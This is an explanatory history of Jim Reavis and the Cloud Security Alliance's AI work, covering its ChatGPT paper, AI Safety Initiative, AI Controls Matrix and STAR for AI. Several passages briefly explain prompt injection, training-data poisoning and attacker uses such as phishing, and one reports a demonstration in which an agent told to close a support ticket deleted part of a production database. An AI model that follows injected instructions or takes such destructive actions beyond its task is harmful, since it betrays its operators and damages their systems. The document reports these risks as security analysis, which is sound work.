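# Jim Reavis and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative

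## From cloud security to a first paper on ChatGPT, 1998 to 2023

Jim Reavis is the co-founder and chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, sells training and certificates, and keeps a public register of how cloud companies protect their customers' data. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet instead of running one's own machines. In 2023 Reavis began steering CSA toward artificial intelligence, first with a paper on ChatGPT and then with an AI Safety Initiative, launched that December, which several of the largest AI companies joined. He came to AI from computer security, and most of CSA's work on AI follows a method it had developed for the cloud.

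Reavis earned a degree in business and computer science in 1987 and went to work for a bank, which made him its IT manager. That job drew him into security in 1988, and he found he liked it more than finance. He tells this story in a July 2025 Techstrong TV interview, *Jim Reavis CEO and Co-founder of Cloud Security Alliance*. In 1998 he founded SecurityPortal, a website for security news and services, with Kirk and Mary Shroyer. Kurt Seifried, who wrote about Linux security for the site, described its beginnings in a Linux.com interview excerpted in Webster's *Kurt Seifried interview* (2000). Seifried is also listed first on CSA's 2023 ChatGPT paper.

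Reavis left SecurityPortal in 2000 in what SC Media's *Jim Reavis* calls a "successful exit". That May, the consulting firm AtomicTangerine presented the site as its first spin-off, under a new chief executive. Oonk (2000) forwarded the announcement, *AtomicTangerine Announces First Spin-Off, SecurityPortal.com*, to a security mailing list. According to SC Media's *Jim Reavis, president, Reavis Consulting Group*, Reavis also advised security start-ups, ran marketing for a European security software company and was executive director of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), a professional body.

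### The method CSA built for the cloud

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *History*, CSA began with a talk Reavis gave in November 2008 at an ISSA forum for chief information security officers (CISOs) in Las Vegas. He ended it with a call to secure cloud computing. By the same account, he and Nils Puhlmann then sketched a mission for a new group, and dozens of volunteers researched, wrote and edited its first white paper in time for the 2009 RSA Conference, a large annual security gathering in San Francisco. The paper gave cloud customers and providers advice in 15 areas. Dark Reading's *Cloud Security Needs Its Rainmaker* (2009) praised "a herculean effort" but complained that the group had left one area out.

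It is hard to check a company against prose guidance, so in 2010 CSA followed its guidance with a list, the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM). Each item is a control objective, a security or governance result that an organisation must achieve and can be assessed on. The list has 197 objectives in 17 domains, according to CSA's *Cloud Controls Matrix*. In 2012 CSA added a public registry called STAR, where anyone can look up how well a provider meets these objectives.

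Suppose a hospital wants to keep patient records with a cloud provider. One control objective might be that the provider encrypts the records it stores. In a self-assessment, which CSA calls Level 1, the provider answers each question in CSA's questionnaire with yes, no or "not applicable" and can justify its answer, but the hospital has to take the provider's word. In a third-party audit, which CSA calls Level 2, an independent assessor checks whether the provider actually encrypts the records. According to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*, the Level 1 questionnaire has more than 250 questions, and any cloud provider can file one for free. A provider can complete both levels, and one Cloud Security Alliance *STAR Registry Listing* (2022) includes a questionnaire alongside an audit for the Chinese market.

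Level 1 has an obvious weakness, since companies assess themselves. Both levels are also only as useful as CSA's list of controls, because they tell the hospital only whether the provider has the controls on that list. This was acceptable for cloud storage, because security specialists already knew how to protect stored data, for example by encrypting a disk.

CSA gives the guidance away and charges for other things, including memberships and a certificate for individuals who pass a cloud security exam. For tax purposes it is a business league, the same category as a chamber of commerce, and donors cannot deduct gifts to it. It took in $9.37 million in 2023 and spent $8.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance*. Donations and grants do not seem to matter much. Siviq lists none for 2020, against $5.5 million from CSA's own programmes. For 2019, Cloud Security Alliance's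 *Form 990*, its annual tax return, lists about $2.2 million from memberships and $1.2 million from the certificate. Members also sponsor its events.

Those members include cloud providers, AI companies, start-ups and large customers, so some of the companies that CSA's standards apply to also fund it. The standards may still be good, because the providers know better than most where the problems are, but the funding is a reason to want outside evidence whenever CSA describes its own success.

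### Reavis's two posts

Reavis (2023) first made the case for CSA to take up AI in *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*, when ChatGPT was two months old. He started from a remark by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft that the cloud is "just a bunch of APIs" (application programming interfaces, which let one program call on another). Reavis argued that the cloud beat other forms of computing because people could help themselves to computing power through APIs, and that each time access widened, more people with ideas for new products came in. OpenAI had now offered its GPT-3 models the same way, free to try in a chat window and open to programmers, and he expected the same result.

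As evidence that attackers would benefit too, Reavis cited a talk that some CSA staff had seen in 2021 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Researchers working for Singapore's government had used a rented AI service to write better phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. Reavis wrote that the service was ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. The researchers more likely used an earlier GPT-3 service. Correcting this does not weaken his argument much, and if anything strengthens it, because the attack worked with an older, weaker model.

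Reavis also compared prompt injection to SQL injection after a CISO showed him some prompt injection attacks, in which someone slips instructions into the text a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. SQL injection is an older way to get commands into a database through a web form. The attacks are similar, but the comparison has held up less well. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, while a language model takes in both as one stream of text, with no equally clean way to separate them.

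The post ended with a plan for a white paper on how attackers could use ChatGPT, how defenders could use it, how someone could attack ChatGPT itself, and how a business could use it safely. Reavis had ChatGPT write a first draft.

His second post, "Why the Cloud Security Alliance Needs to Help Secure AI (And You Do, Too)", came out on 24 April 2023, the same day as the finished draft. A month earlier, more than a thousand technologists had signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on AI development. Reavis disagreed, in a passage that Theimer (2023) posted to CSA's members in *How CSA is Addressing AI and ChatGPT*. He argued that a pause would fail because "someone is going to cheat" to get ahead or catch up, and that generative AI was impressive, but not "'Matrix' take-over-the-world impressive". He wrote that "maybe raising a good AI child will create a responsible AI adult", and wanted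 people to work hard on best practices for the AI of the day and developers to apply the lessons to later models.

Reavis's argument that companies would cheat is a good one against a pause that relies on promises, but it is weaker against a pause that governments could inspect and enforce. It also applies to the best practices he proposes, since a company that would cheat on a pause can ignore those too. However, customers can pressure companies to follow best practices. A hospital can refuse to buy from a provider with no STAR entry, but it has no comparable influence over what an AI company trains next.

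The child-rearing plan depends on the remark about *The Matrix*. Learning from each generation of AI works if people can survive the mistakes, and in April 2023 Reavis thought they clearly could. Someone who expected much stronger systems within a few years could agree with his description of ChatGPT and still want the pause.

He was more practical in the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) press release of the same day. He expected companies to adopt AI much as they had adopted the cloud, and mostly through the cloud. He said a typical business had to check the security of a handful of big infrastructure providers and thousands of smaller firms selling software online, and that the smaller firms were the greater problem. AI would presumably add to this work. CSA therefore needed to extend its control frameworks and certification to AI, and he asked its volunteers to help draw up the roadmap.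 This led to the AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI, both from 2025.

### *Security Implications of ChatGPT*

CSA published *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) at the RSA Conference as a release candidate, a near-final draft. The paper's download page is dated 2 August 2023 and credits nine CSA staff and volunteers, with Seifried first. Reavis is not among them, though the paper's four parts correspond to the four questions in his January post.

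The part on attackers is the most systematic. In the slide version of *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, Seifried and his colleagues rated five uses:

| What an attacker could use ChatGPT for | Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: working out which applications a target runs | Medium | Low | High |
| Foothold assistance: finding and exploiting flaws in code | Medium | Medium | Medium |
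| Reconnaissance: gathering information on a target | Low | Medium | Low |
| Phishing | Medium | Low | High |
| Polymorphic code: malware that keeps changing its appearance | High | High | Medium |

Only polymorphic code, which keeps rewriting itself, got the top rating. It can evade antivirus scanners because they often recognise malicious software by its appearance. Phishing, the example that had first caught Reavis's attention, was rated likely but low in impact.

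CSA advertised more than a dozen uses for defenders, and the good ones are modest and concrete. Security teams label attackers' techniques with codes from a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK. An analyst who sees the code T1059.001 can ask ChatGPT what it means, learn that it covers malicious scripts in Microsoft's PowerShell, and get advice on prevention. Another analyst can ask it to write a search query for suspicious logins in Microsoft's security software, which saves time during an intrusion. Seifried and his colleagues also pointed developers to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant with a filter for insecure code. *Weighing the cybersecurity pros and cons of ChatGPT* (2023), a summary by the security company Barracuda, adds writing policies and automating the standard steps of incident response to the list of uses.

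The paper compared ChatGPT to an intern who was eager to help but lacked expertise and was sometimes out of date. ChatGPT could convert text into a simple encoding, but it often got hashes wrong. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file. This warning no longer applies to models that can run code, since they can use an ordinary program to do the calculation.

*State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, which the Cloud Security Alliance reposted from the vendor Darktrace, reports that 77% of security teams' toolkits include AI and that trust in it lags behind. Darktrace sells AI security products, and the figure doesn't measure whether the tools make teams safer. Still, it fits the expectation that defenders would find many uses for AI, and the lag in trust fits the comparison of AI to an intern.

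The third part, on attacking ChatGPT, includes some ordinary web security risks. A user might connect to a fake site, or an intruder might alter a saved conversation so that ChatGPT continues from a false history. The list of future attacks is more interesting. An attacker could run up a chatbot owner's bill with requests that never finish, or get the chatbot to list the internal systems it can reach or make legally dangerous statements. Someone could also plant bad data in a model's training, and Seifried and his colleagues were not sure anyone would ever be able to remove it.

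The warning about prompt injection has held up best of all these. In 2023 a typical attack made a product-support bot answer questions on other subjects. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands, can do far more damage. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*, a vendor's demonstration from 2026, an agent told to close a support ticket deleted part of a live database. The protections available in 2023 were access controls, encrypted connections and monitoring. Monitoring might catch an injection, but the other two do nothing about one that arrives in a document an authorised user has opened. The cloud method did not work well here because nobody could yet specify a control that would solve the problem.

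The fourth part, on responsible use, is the thinnest. Seifried and his colleagues left the specifics to a follow-up paper and offered six general steps, which OODA Loop's *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) reprints. They advised companies to write a usage policy that keeps personal data out of the tool, limit access, encrypt connections, monitor use, encourage staff to report problems and keep up with the field. Most of this advice would apply to any new web service. In the conclusion, they called for input from regulators, citing the Italian data protection authority's temporary halt to ChatGPT that March, and promised a full usage policy later.

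### How people received it

The coverage was friendly but not very searching. In early May, the security vendor Tenable recommended the 54-page paper as "nifty and free" in its weekly digest, *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, and praised it for avoiding too much technical detail. The analysis site OODA Loop was more enthusiastic, calling the conclusion "up to the minute, strident, confident, informative". It had chosen the paper partly because of an earlier interview with Paul Kurtz, who sat on CSA's board. OODA Loop mostly reprinted long extracts, and neither it nor Tenable tested the advice.

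Volunteers and local chapters translated the paper, and CSA published it in Japanese in June 2023, Korean in August and Chinese in November. When CSA announced a larger AI programme, it cited the paper's "widespread popularity" but gave no figures.

On the forum of ISC2, a professional body that certifies security workers, Caute_cautim recommended the paper in a post titled *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) guide to ChatGPT*. The only reply, from a user called JoePete, sarcastically praised CSA for putting such documents behind an account sign-up that also collected marketing data. This was one person's complaint, and by late 2025 CSA was offering at least one of its older publications without an account. But CSA relies on memberships and certificates for income, so it has an obvious use for the names of people who read its free papers.

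That August, Reavis gave a talk on generative AI, with a call to action for the industry, at ISSA's *Generative AI* (2023) session for security executives. Nearly fifteen years earlier, his talk on the cloud at another ISSA forum had led to CSA.

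## The AI Safety Initiative and its early guidance, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) named Caleb Sima, a security executive and entrepreneur, chair of its AI Safety Initiative and asked him to develop the initiative's strategy. The initiative launched publicly on 12 December, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined as partners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also took part. More than 1,500 people had signed up, the most for any CSA effort in the organization's 14 years.

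The volunteers split into four working groups. One studied the technology and its risks, another took on governance and compliance, a third was to write controls for AI, and the last worked out who inside a company should be responsible for what. The groups were to write free guidance that would help customers of any size with generative AI and also help people prepare for much more powerful systems.

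The five companies promised very little in public, and none named a sum of money, a deadline or a change to how it would train or release models. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, offered the company's expertise. Phil Venables of Google Cloud connected the project to Google's own security framework for AI, and Matt Knight of OpenAI said he was glad to work in partnership on new frameworks. The announcement included no statement from Amazon or Microsoft.

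The companies did give staff time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page lists Clinton, Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and Nick Hamilton of OpenAI on the executive committee, and Hamilton also helped with one of the 2024 papers. This gives the companies a direct say in CSA's standards. Other paying members get a say through the AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council, which oversees the AI work and helps shape its strategy. Companies can also become "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors", and CSA directs those interested to its sales address on its *AI Safety Working Group* page.

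### Reavis's case for shared guidance

Reavis had wanted CSA to work on AI for several years. According to Duo's *New Initiative Seeks to Bring Collaboration to AI Security*, the push came when companies began delivering generative AI through the cloud. He floated ideas to industry partners, some of whom responded. He explained his reasons at more length in an early 2024 interview.

In 2023 Reavis had rejected a pause in AI development because he thought someone would cheat. He now borrowed a different argument from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom he had heard on a podcast. The argument was that people keep finding new uses for AI and new problems with it, so the industry has to build guardrails while everyone is adopting the technology. Reavis added that much more powerful systems might come sooner than people expected, and that an industry with some practice at revising its rules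 would cope with them better.

This is right about many ordinary problems. Security teams learned how prompt injection works largely because people were using chatbots, and a committee would not have thought of most of the tricks in advance. But it isn't a strong argument against the pause people actually proposed. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, during which businesses could have kept using GPT-4 and finding its problems.

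The lessons also have to carry over from one generation of models to the next. In the same interview, Reavis predicted that new models would appear within about a year with abilities nobody could foresee. If he was right, guidance for the old models might not fit the new ones. Altman ran a company that a halt would have hurt.

Reavis also thought a shared standard would save everyone work, since CSA could write the common guidance once and give it away. He expected some duplication because governments have a duty to protect their citizens, but he estimated that the different groups were "80, 90%" in agreement. CISA and its British counterpart had just published joint guidelines on secure AI development with other countries.

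The figure is a guess, but Spleiss (2024), a CSA volunteer, similarly observed in *AI Resilience* that most AI regulations have overlapping requirements. She meant this partly as a complaint, because she found hardly any radically new ideas in them for making AI safer. It is easy to agree that AI should be reliable and subject to human oversight, but much harder to say how people should oversee a system that works faster than they do.

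A bigger problem is that counting points of agreement doesn't measure how much each one matters. Two cities could have building codes that match on 90% of the rules and differ only on earthquakes. In AI, people probably agree most about encryption and access control, and least about what to do with a model that could help someone build a weapon or that might escape human control. CSA was slow to address these risks. In August 2026, the CSAI Foundation, the non-profit that now carries on the initiative's work, was still defining its controls for catastrophic AI risks. A free standard for the easy 80% is still worth having because it saves a small company from reading a dozen frameworks, but the missing 20% could contain most of the danger.

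Reavis told Duo that governments would regulate AI more heavily than they had the cloud, and that the companies were "more welcoming" this time because the stakes were higher. He said the frontier companies, which build the largest models, thought the effects could be existential and did not want all the responsibility. He had not studied the EU's AI Act in detail, but people had told him it was reasonable.

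Reavis had spoken to these companies, so this is decent evidence of what they were telling a partner, but weaker evidence of what they would do about a specific law. Later in 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic cautiously supported it after lawmakers softened it, and the governor vetoed it.

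According to SecurityWeek's *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, CSA wanted to complement public programmes "with a healthy degree of industry self-regulation". Some of its volunteers trusted the industry less. Spleiss argued that companies would probably neglect anything that did not bring in revenue, so regulators should make resilience mandatory. Ken Huang, who co-chaired two of the working groups, similarly warned in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2024) against relying on a handful of large companies to regulate themselves.

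### AI safety and AI security

CSA called its programme an AI *Safety* Initiative, although most of the people in it worked in security. The two words mean different things. When a hospital uses an AI system to help with diagnosis, a thief who breaks in and copies patients' records causes a security failure. A safety failure can happen without an attacker, for example if the system gives worse advice about some patients because its training data left them out.

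Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use intent to distinguish safety, which is about avoiding unintended harm, from security, which is about withstanding deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line might garble, so she attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. But a checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have.

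Engineers therefore need different tools for safety and security, and a system can pass a test of one while failing a test of the other. A self-driving car might drive well until someone hacks it. The hacker can then crash the car, which is why Lin and colleagues say that safety often depends on security. Security can depend on safety too, since a model that accepts its input too readily is easier to manipulate through prompt injection.

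Huang's account is looser. He describes security in the traditional way, as keeping a system's data confidential, its workings intact and its service available. Safety, for him, takes in human well-being and ethics more broadly, including fairness, reliability and alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to match human values. He discusses the possibility that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he suggests that blockchains might help communities agree on values for AI. (It is hard to see how. A blockchain can record what people have agreed on, but it can't make them agree.)

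Huang says CSA planned to deal with security in its first papers and to cover both security and safety in the long term, so the initiative's name partly described work still to come.

Reavis does not seem to have said publicly how he would distinguish safety from security. In the 2024 interview he used "safely" and "responsibly" more or less together, and he discussed attacks on AI systems, explaining their answers, and copyright without dividing them into two kinds of problem. His usage is closer to Huang's broad sense of safety than to the definition that Lin and colleagues later proposed. This probably made it easier to bring everyone into one programme, but it also made it easier to mistake progress on security for progress on safety.

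Sima has estimated that 95 percent of protecting AI is ordinary security. This is plausible as an estimate of the work involved, since an AI system runs on computers that need patches and holds data that needs access controls. Reavis made a similar point when he said that businesses adopting AI often had to ask first whether they governed their data well. But the other five percent includes unsolved problems such as prompt injection. The estimate also covers only protection from attack, and a company could secure its AI systems and still have a model that pursues the wrong goal.

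### The papers of May 2024

CSA released three papers at the RSA Conference in May 2024. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance releases three papers offering guidance for AI implementation*, Sima describes the goal as "practical and sensible frameworks" for security teams. Reavis made a grander claim, calling thought leadership "the guiding force in the evolution of AI applications". The paper on responsibilities comes closest to Sima's goal.

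Its lead authors, Huang and Huang (2024), in *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, started from cloud computing's "shared responsibility model", which divides security duties between a provider and its customer. They split an AI system into a platform (the model and the machines it runs on), an application built on top, and the people who use it. The customer's share of the work depends on what it rents. For a hospital, it would look roughly like this:

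| What the hospital rents | What the provider looks after | What the hospital looks after |
|---|---|---|
| A finished AI application | Infrastructure, security controls and compliance | Configuring the application for its own needs |
| A platform for building applications | The core AI capabilities | Safe use of the model, training data and changes to the model's behaviour |
| Computing infrastructure only | Little beyond the rented machines | Everything else, including the model and its security |

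Huang and Huang then covered a company's internal duties to protect training data, secure the model, and find and fix weaknesses. For each duty, they proposed a measure of success, a way to carry out and monitor the work, the access controls needed, and the standards that apply. They also assigned four roles under a scheme called RACI, in which one team is *responsible* for doing the work, one person is *accountable* for the result, and others are *consulted* or *informed*.

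For example, the data management team checks that training data is genuine, and the chief data officer answers for the work. The lawyers and compliance staff give advice, and the security team is told the outcome. The company measures what share of its data it has checked and aims for 100% over a set period. Assigning roles this way deals with a real problem, because companies often neglect a task when each department assumes that another is doing it.

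Some of the numbers are less convincing. Huang and Huang suggested cutting identifiable personal data by 99%, with stricter treatment for names and card numbers than for details such as age, postcode and gender. But those three details together can often identify one person, so a hospital could meet the target and still expose some of its patients.

The larger limitation is how the paper divides responsibility. Huang and Huang assigned the model's safety, design and training to the platform layer. For a hospital that rents a finished application, that layer belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Google. The hospital's security chief can follow the paper carefully and still be unable to find out whether the underlying model is safe.

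Spleiss took on the harder question of how to measure whether an AI system holds up under stress. She divided this into three qualities. *Resistance* is how well a system maintains a minimum level of performance while someone attacks or misuses it. *Resilience* is how quickly and fully it recovers afterwards. *Plasticity*, a term she took from psychology and materials science, is how the system changes lastingly, whether it breaks permanently or becomes stronger. If someone fed the hospital's system false information, resistance would be whether its advice stayed acceptable, resilience would be how long the repair took, and plasticity would be whether the incident had left the system better or worse a month later.

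Each quality gets a score from 0 to 10. Spleiss gave the example 16:5-8-3, where 16 is the total and the other numbers are the scores for resistance, resilience and plasticity. Such a system resists attacks moderately well, recovers well and learns little from them. She preferred to show the separate scores because two systems with the same total can have different weaknesses, which matters to someone combining the systems.

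Spleiss's proposal is a sensible way to think about resilience, but it isn't yet a benchmark, because she did not say which attacks to try, how long a recovery should take or what earns a 5 instead of a 6. Two assessors could give the same system very different scores, and nobody could show that either was wrong. She contrasted her proposal with HELM, a Stanford project that by her count ran models through 87 scenarios and scored them on 50 metrics. HELM may measure resilience too narrowly, as she argued, but it does run tests. Governments would struggle to act on her call to make resilience mandatory until someone develops tests for it.

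The third paper of the series, *Principles to Practice* (2024), is a guide to the law. It covers European and Californian privacy rules, the US law on health records, anti-discrimination law and the AI regulations that were then forthcoming. *Principles to Practice* argues that the privacy laws were a foundation but gave no specific guidance on risks peculiar to AI, such as hallucination, where a model makes up false statements, possibly about a real person. It also covers liability, intellectual property and monitoring a system after its release. A guide like this is useful to a company that doesn't know which laws apply to it, but it goes out of date quickly.

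### Later papers

In September, Cloud Security Alliance's *Don’t Panic! Getting Real about AI Governance* (2024) treated governance as a question of maturity, in which a company improves by stages instead of passing or failing. In November, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Offers Framework for Trustworthy AI* (2024), another group of volunteers argued that auditors should look beyond legal compliance. A company can obey every rule and still run an unreliable system, particularly when the rules are older than the technology.

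The series on responsibilities continued in October with an instalment on risk management, regulation and company culture, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance releases second paper on ethical implementation of AI* (2024). It also gave advice on harder management problems, including "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. This is a good subject for CSA, because a hospital's access controls don't help much if a doctor pastes patient notes into a chatbot at home. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), published that January, moved on to putting AI tools and applications into practice.

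The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says the initiative had produced more than 30 papers by March 2026, but it has been less forthcoming about results. There seems to be no public study of whether companies that follow the papers have fewer incidents than companies that don't, and such a study would be difficult without knowing which companies follow them.

### A second coalition

In July 2024, OASIS Open (2024), a standards organisation, announced that it would host the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another body for AI security guidance. All five of CSA's launch partners were founding sponsors, along with IBM, Intel, NVIDIA and several others. Clinton and Hamilton, who sat on CSA's executive committee, supplied statements. Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chaired the new coalition's board, wanted to "eliminate redundancy". CSA had launched its own initiative with much the same hope seven months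 earlier.

Google was probably already working on CoSAI when it joined CSA's launch. Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent "the past year" bringing the coalition together. Phil Venables had also welcomed the CSA initiative on Google's behalf in December.

The two bodies' work only partly overlaps. CoSAI is narrower and more technical, with early work on tracing where the parts of an AI system come from and on preparing security teams for AI-assisted attacks. Its charter, quoted in DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024), excludes bias, hallucinations, misinformation and other matters of content, several of which CSA's volunteers were writing about. But CoSAI also planned a catalogue of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard for companies,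 and one of CSA's four working groups was already responsible for writing AI controls.

Reavis argued that the different groups agreed on 80 or 90 percent and that one free standard would save everybody work. If so, the five companies best placed to benefit should not have needed a second coalition. Perhaps they wanted a forum for engineers as well as one for customers and auditors. They may also have wanted more control, since sponsors held the seats on CoSAI's technical steering committee until March 2025. *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025) reports that the coalition's board that month invited OWASP, a software security non-profit, to become the first non-sponsor with a seat.

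CSA announced its own seat on the committee in March 2026, 20 months after CoSAI's launch. Reavis said that working with a standards organisation like CoSAI would make what CSA develops "interoperable, scalable, and globally relevant". In early 2024 he had expected CSA to provide the consensus that others could use, but CSA was now joining another organisation's committee to help find it. The seat lets CSA object when its guidance and CoSAI's conflict, but a company that wants to secure its AI still has to read both.

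## Controls, certification and training, 2025 to 2026

In his early 2024 interview, Reavis predicted that CSA would have "a fully baked certification program" for AI within about a year. In the cloud, the pressure to get certified had fallen mainly on providers, but he thought companies using AI would need certificates too.

The work took nearly two years. CSA published a pledge in June 2025 and its list of AI controls in July, opened its registry to AI self-assessments in October, and awarded its first higher-level certificates on 20 November. A delay of about ten months is reasonable for a new standard, but "fully baked" was optimistic, since CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* calls the higher level an "initial version" to use while people develop better ways of assessing AI. Reavis was half right about users. The list has controls for companies that only use AI, but the first three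 organisations to earn the higher-level certificate all sell software.

### A promise before an audit

CSA started with the AI Trustworthy Pledge. Companies that sign it promise to put users' safety first, obey the law, be transparent about their AI systems, develop and run AI ethically (including being fair and able to explain results), and protect personal data (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Okta, Zscaler and a Deloitte consulting firm were among the first to sign, and each signatory gets a digital badge to display. Reavis told Techstrong TV that more than a hundred companies had signed in less than a month.

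He cheerfully admitted to stealing the idea from Jen Easterly, who had run a "Secure by Design" pledge for software makers as head of CISA. He argued that nobody needs to audit every detail, since there can be several good ways to do something, and that it was important to record companies' commitment while CSA built the audits. On transparency, he argued that the inventors of these systems are often surprised by how the systems behave, so companies should make it possible to find out afterward why a system acted as it did.

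The CISA pledge was a good model, but CSA left out the most useful part. Easterly's signatories agreed to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year, such as getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication. CSA's pledge has no targets or deadline, and part of it only commits signatories to obeying the law. A hospital can't learn much about a supplier from a badge that almost any supplier could earn. Still, Reavis presented the pledge as a precursor to measurement, and measurement did follow.

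### How the AI Controls Matrix works

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is CSA's list of control objectives for AI. Version 1 had 243 objectives in 18 domains, according to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* by CSA's chief technology officer, Catteddu (2025). Seventeen of the domains come from the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), and the new one, Model Security, has 13 controls. CSA also added AI controls to the older domains. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* includes "Agent Access Restriction" and "Guardrails" alongside controls for clean desks, cabling and automatic screen locks.

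Each control has five kinds of tag:

- its type, which is AI, cloud or both
- who owns it
- which layers of the technology it applies to, from the physical building up to the data
- which stages of an AI system's life it applies to, from preparation to retirement
- which of nine threats it addresses, such as data poisoning or model theft

The tags are useful because few companies need the whole list. A hospital that rents an AI application can filter for the controls assigned to customers and skip the ones on training a model.

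Under control MDS-09 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, companies should sign models cryptographically and verify the signatures "any time the model changes hands or is loaded from storage". The checks address the risk of tampering. For example, one company might train a model that reads X-rays, a second build an application around it, a cloud operator run the application, and a hospital use it. Someone who secretly swapped the model file for an altered one could make the system miss tumours.

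The model provider creates a digital signature from the file and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. The check fails if the file has changed at all, and an attacker can't make a valid new signature without the private key. The preceding control, MDS-08, uses checksums, which an attacker may be able to replace.

Under this wording, the model provider has to sign the model file, since it holds the private key. The application builder should verify the signature when the file arrives, and whoever loads the model onto the cloud operator's machines should verify it again. The hospital never handles the file, so it can only ask its supplier for proof.

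CSA's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which resembles its cloud questionnaire, has at least one question for each control. For MDS-09, the question is essentially whether the provider signs its models and checks the signatures. A provider can easily answer "yes", but an auditor who followed CSA's guidelines would read the documented signing process, find out who can reach the private keys and how often the provider changes them, and confirm that it signed every version before release. The auditor would also review how customers get the public key and whether anyone verifies signatures before a model goes into use.

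Model signing is a good control because engineers know how to do it and an auditor can tell if they haven't. But a signature shows only who released a model. If someone poisoned the training data, the provider will sign the poisoned model, and every later signature check will pass.

The controls for harder problems are vaguer. To check MDS-07, on hardening models against attack, an auditor confirms that the company used techniques "appropriate" to the model and the threats, but the model doesn't have to reach a particular score. AIS-15 covers prompt injection, which nobody can reliably prevent. A company can presumably meet the control by making a reasonable attempt, and two auditors might disagree about what is reasonable. CSA's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* leaves room for such disagreement by describing its audit steps as not "exhaustive or prescriptive".

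The auditing steps vary sensibly by role. For the control on log records, an auditor at a model provider samples records of model training and access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* directs a customer's auditor to sample records of users' prompts and the responses. The guides also contain mistakes. For example, the entry on safe file formats in the guide for model providers describes the duties of a different role, the companies that connect models to other services.

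### Version 1.1 and other frameworks

CSA released version 1.1 in June 2026, with 247 control objectives and a questionnaire of 320 questions. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* reasonably judged that the four extra controls mattered less than the package of assessment and audit material around them. The package includes comparisons with other frameworks, which Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, summarised:

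| Framework | AICM controls it fully covers | Partly covers | Doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile (US) | 18 | 119 | 110 |

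The AI Act row in this table means that the Act fully covers about a fifth of CSA's list. It doesn't show how much of the Act a company meets by following the AICM. Many of the gaps have little to do with AI, since the Act doesn't prescribe data centre security or encryption, and NIST leaves such things to other documents.

A company worried about the Act needs the opposite comparison, which would show how many of its legal duties the AICM leaves out. Catteddu promised these "reverse mappings" in 2025, but Bregkou's list of what comes with version 1.1 doesn't include them. The ISO row is more useful as it stands, because ISO 42001 describes how a company should organise its management of AI and the AICM can give it specific things to do.

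In the press release for the AICM, Reavis said it "bridges the gap between lofty ethical guidelines and real-world implementation" and let companies "measurably reduce risk" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The first claim is partly true. Six of the controls cover impact assessments, bias and fairness, an ethics committee, explainability (two controls) and human supervision. A company that has promised to be fair now has to assess its systems for bias. But it is much easier to check that an ethics committee exists than that it ever stops anything. CSA published no measurements to support the second claim.

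### What the STAR for AI levels check

STAR for AI extends CSA's public registry to AI systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* sets out three designations:

| Designation | What the company submits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Its answers to the AI questionnaire | The company itself |
| Level 1 (Valid-AI-ted) | The same answers | CSA's language model |
| Level 2 | Answers that have passed Valid-AI-ted, and an ISO 42001 certificate | CSA's language model for the answers, and an accredited certification body for ISO 42001 |

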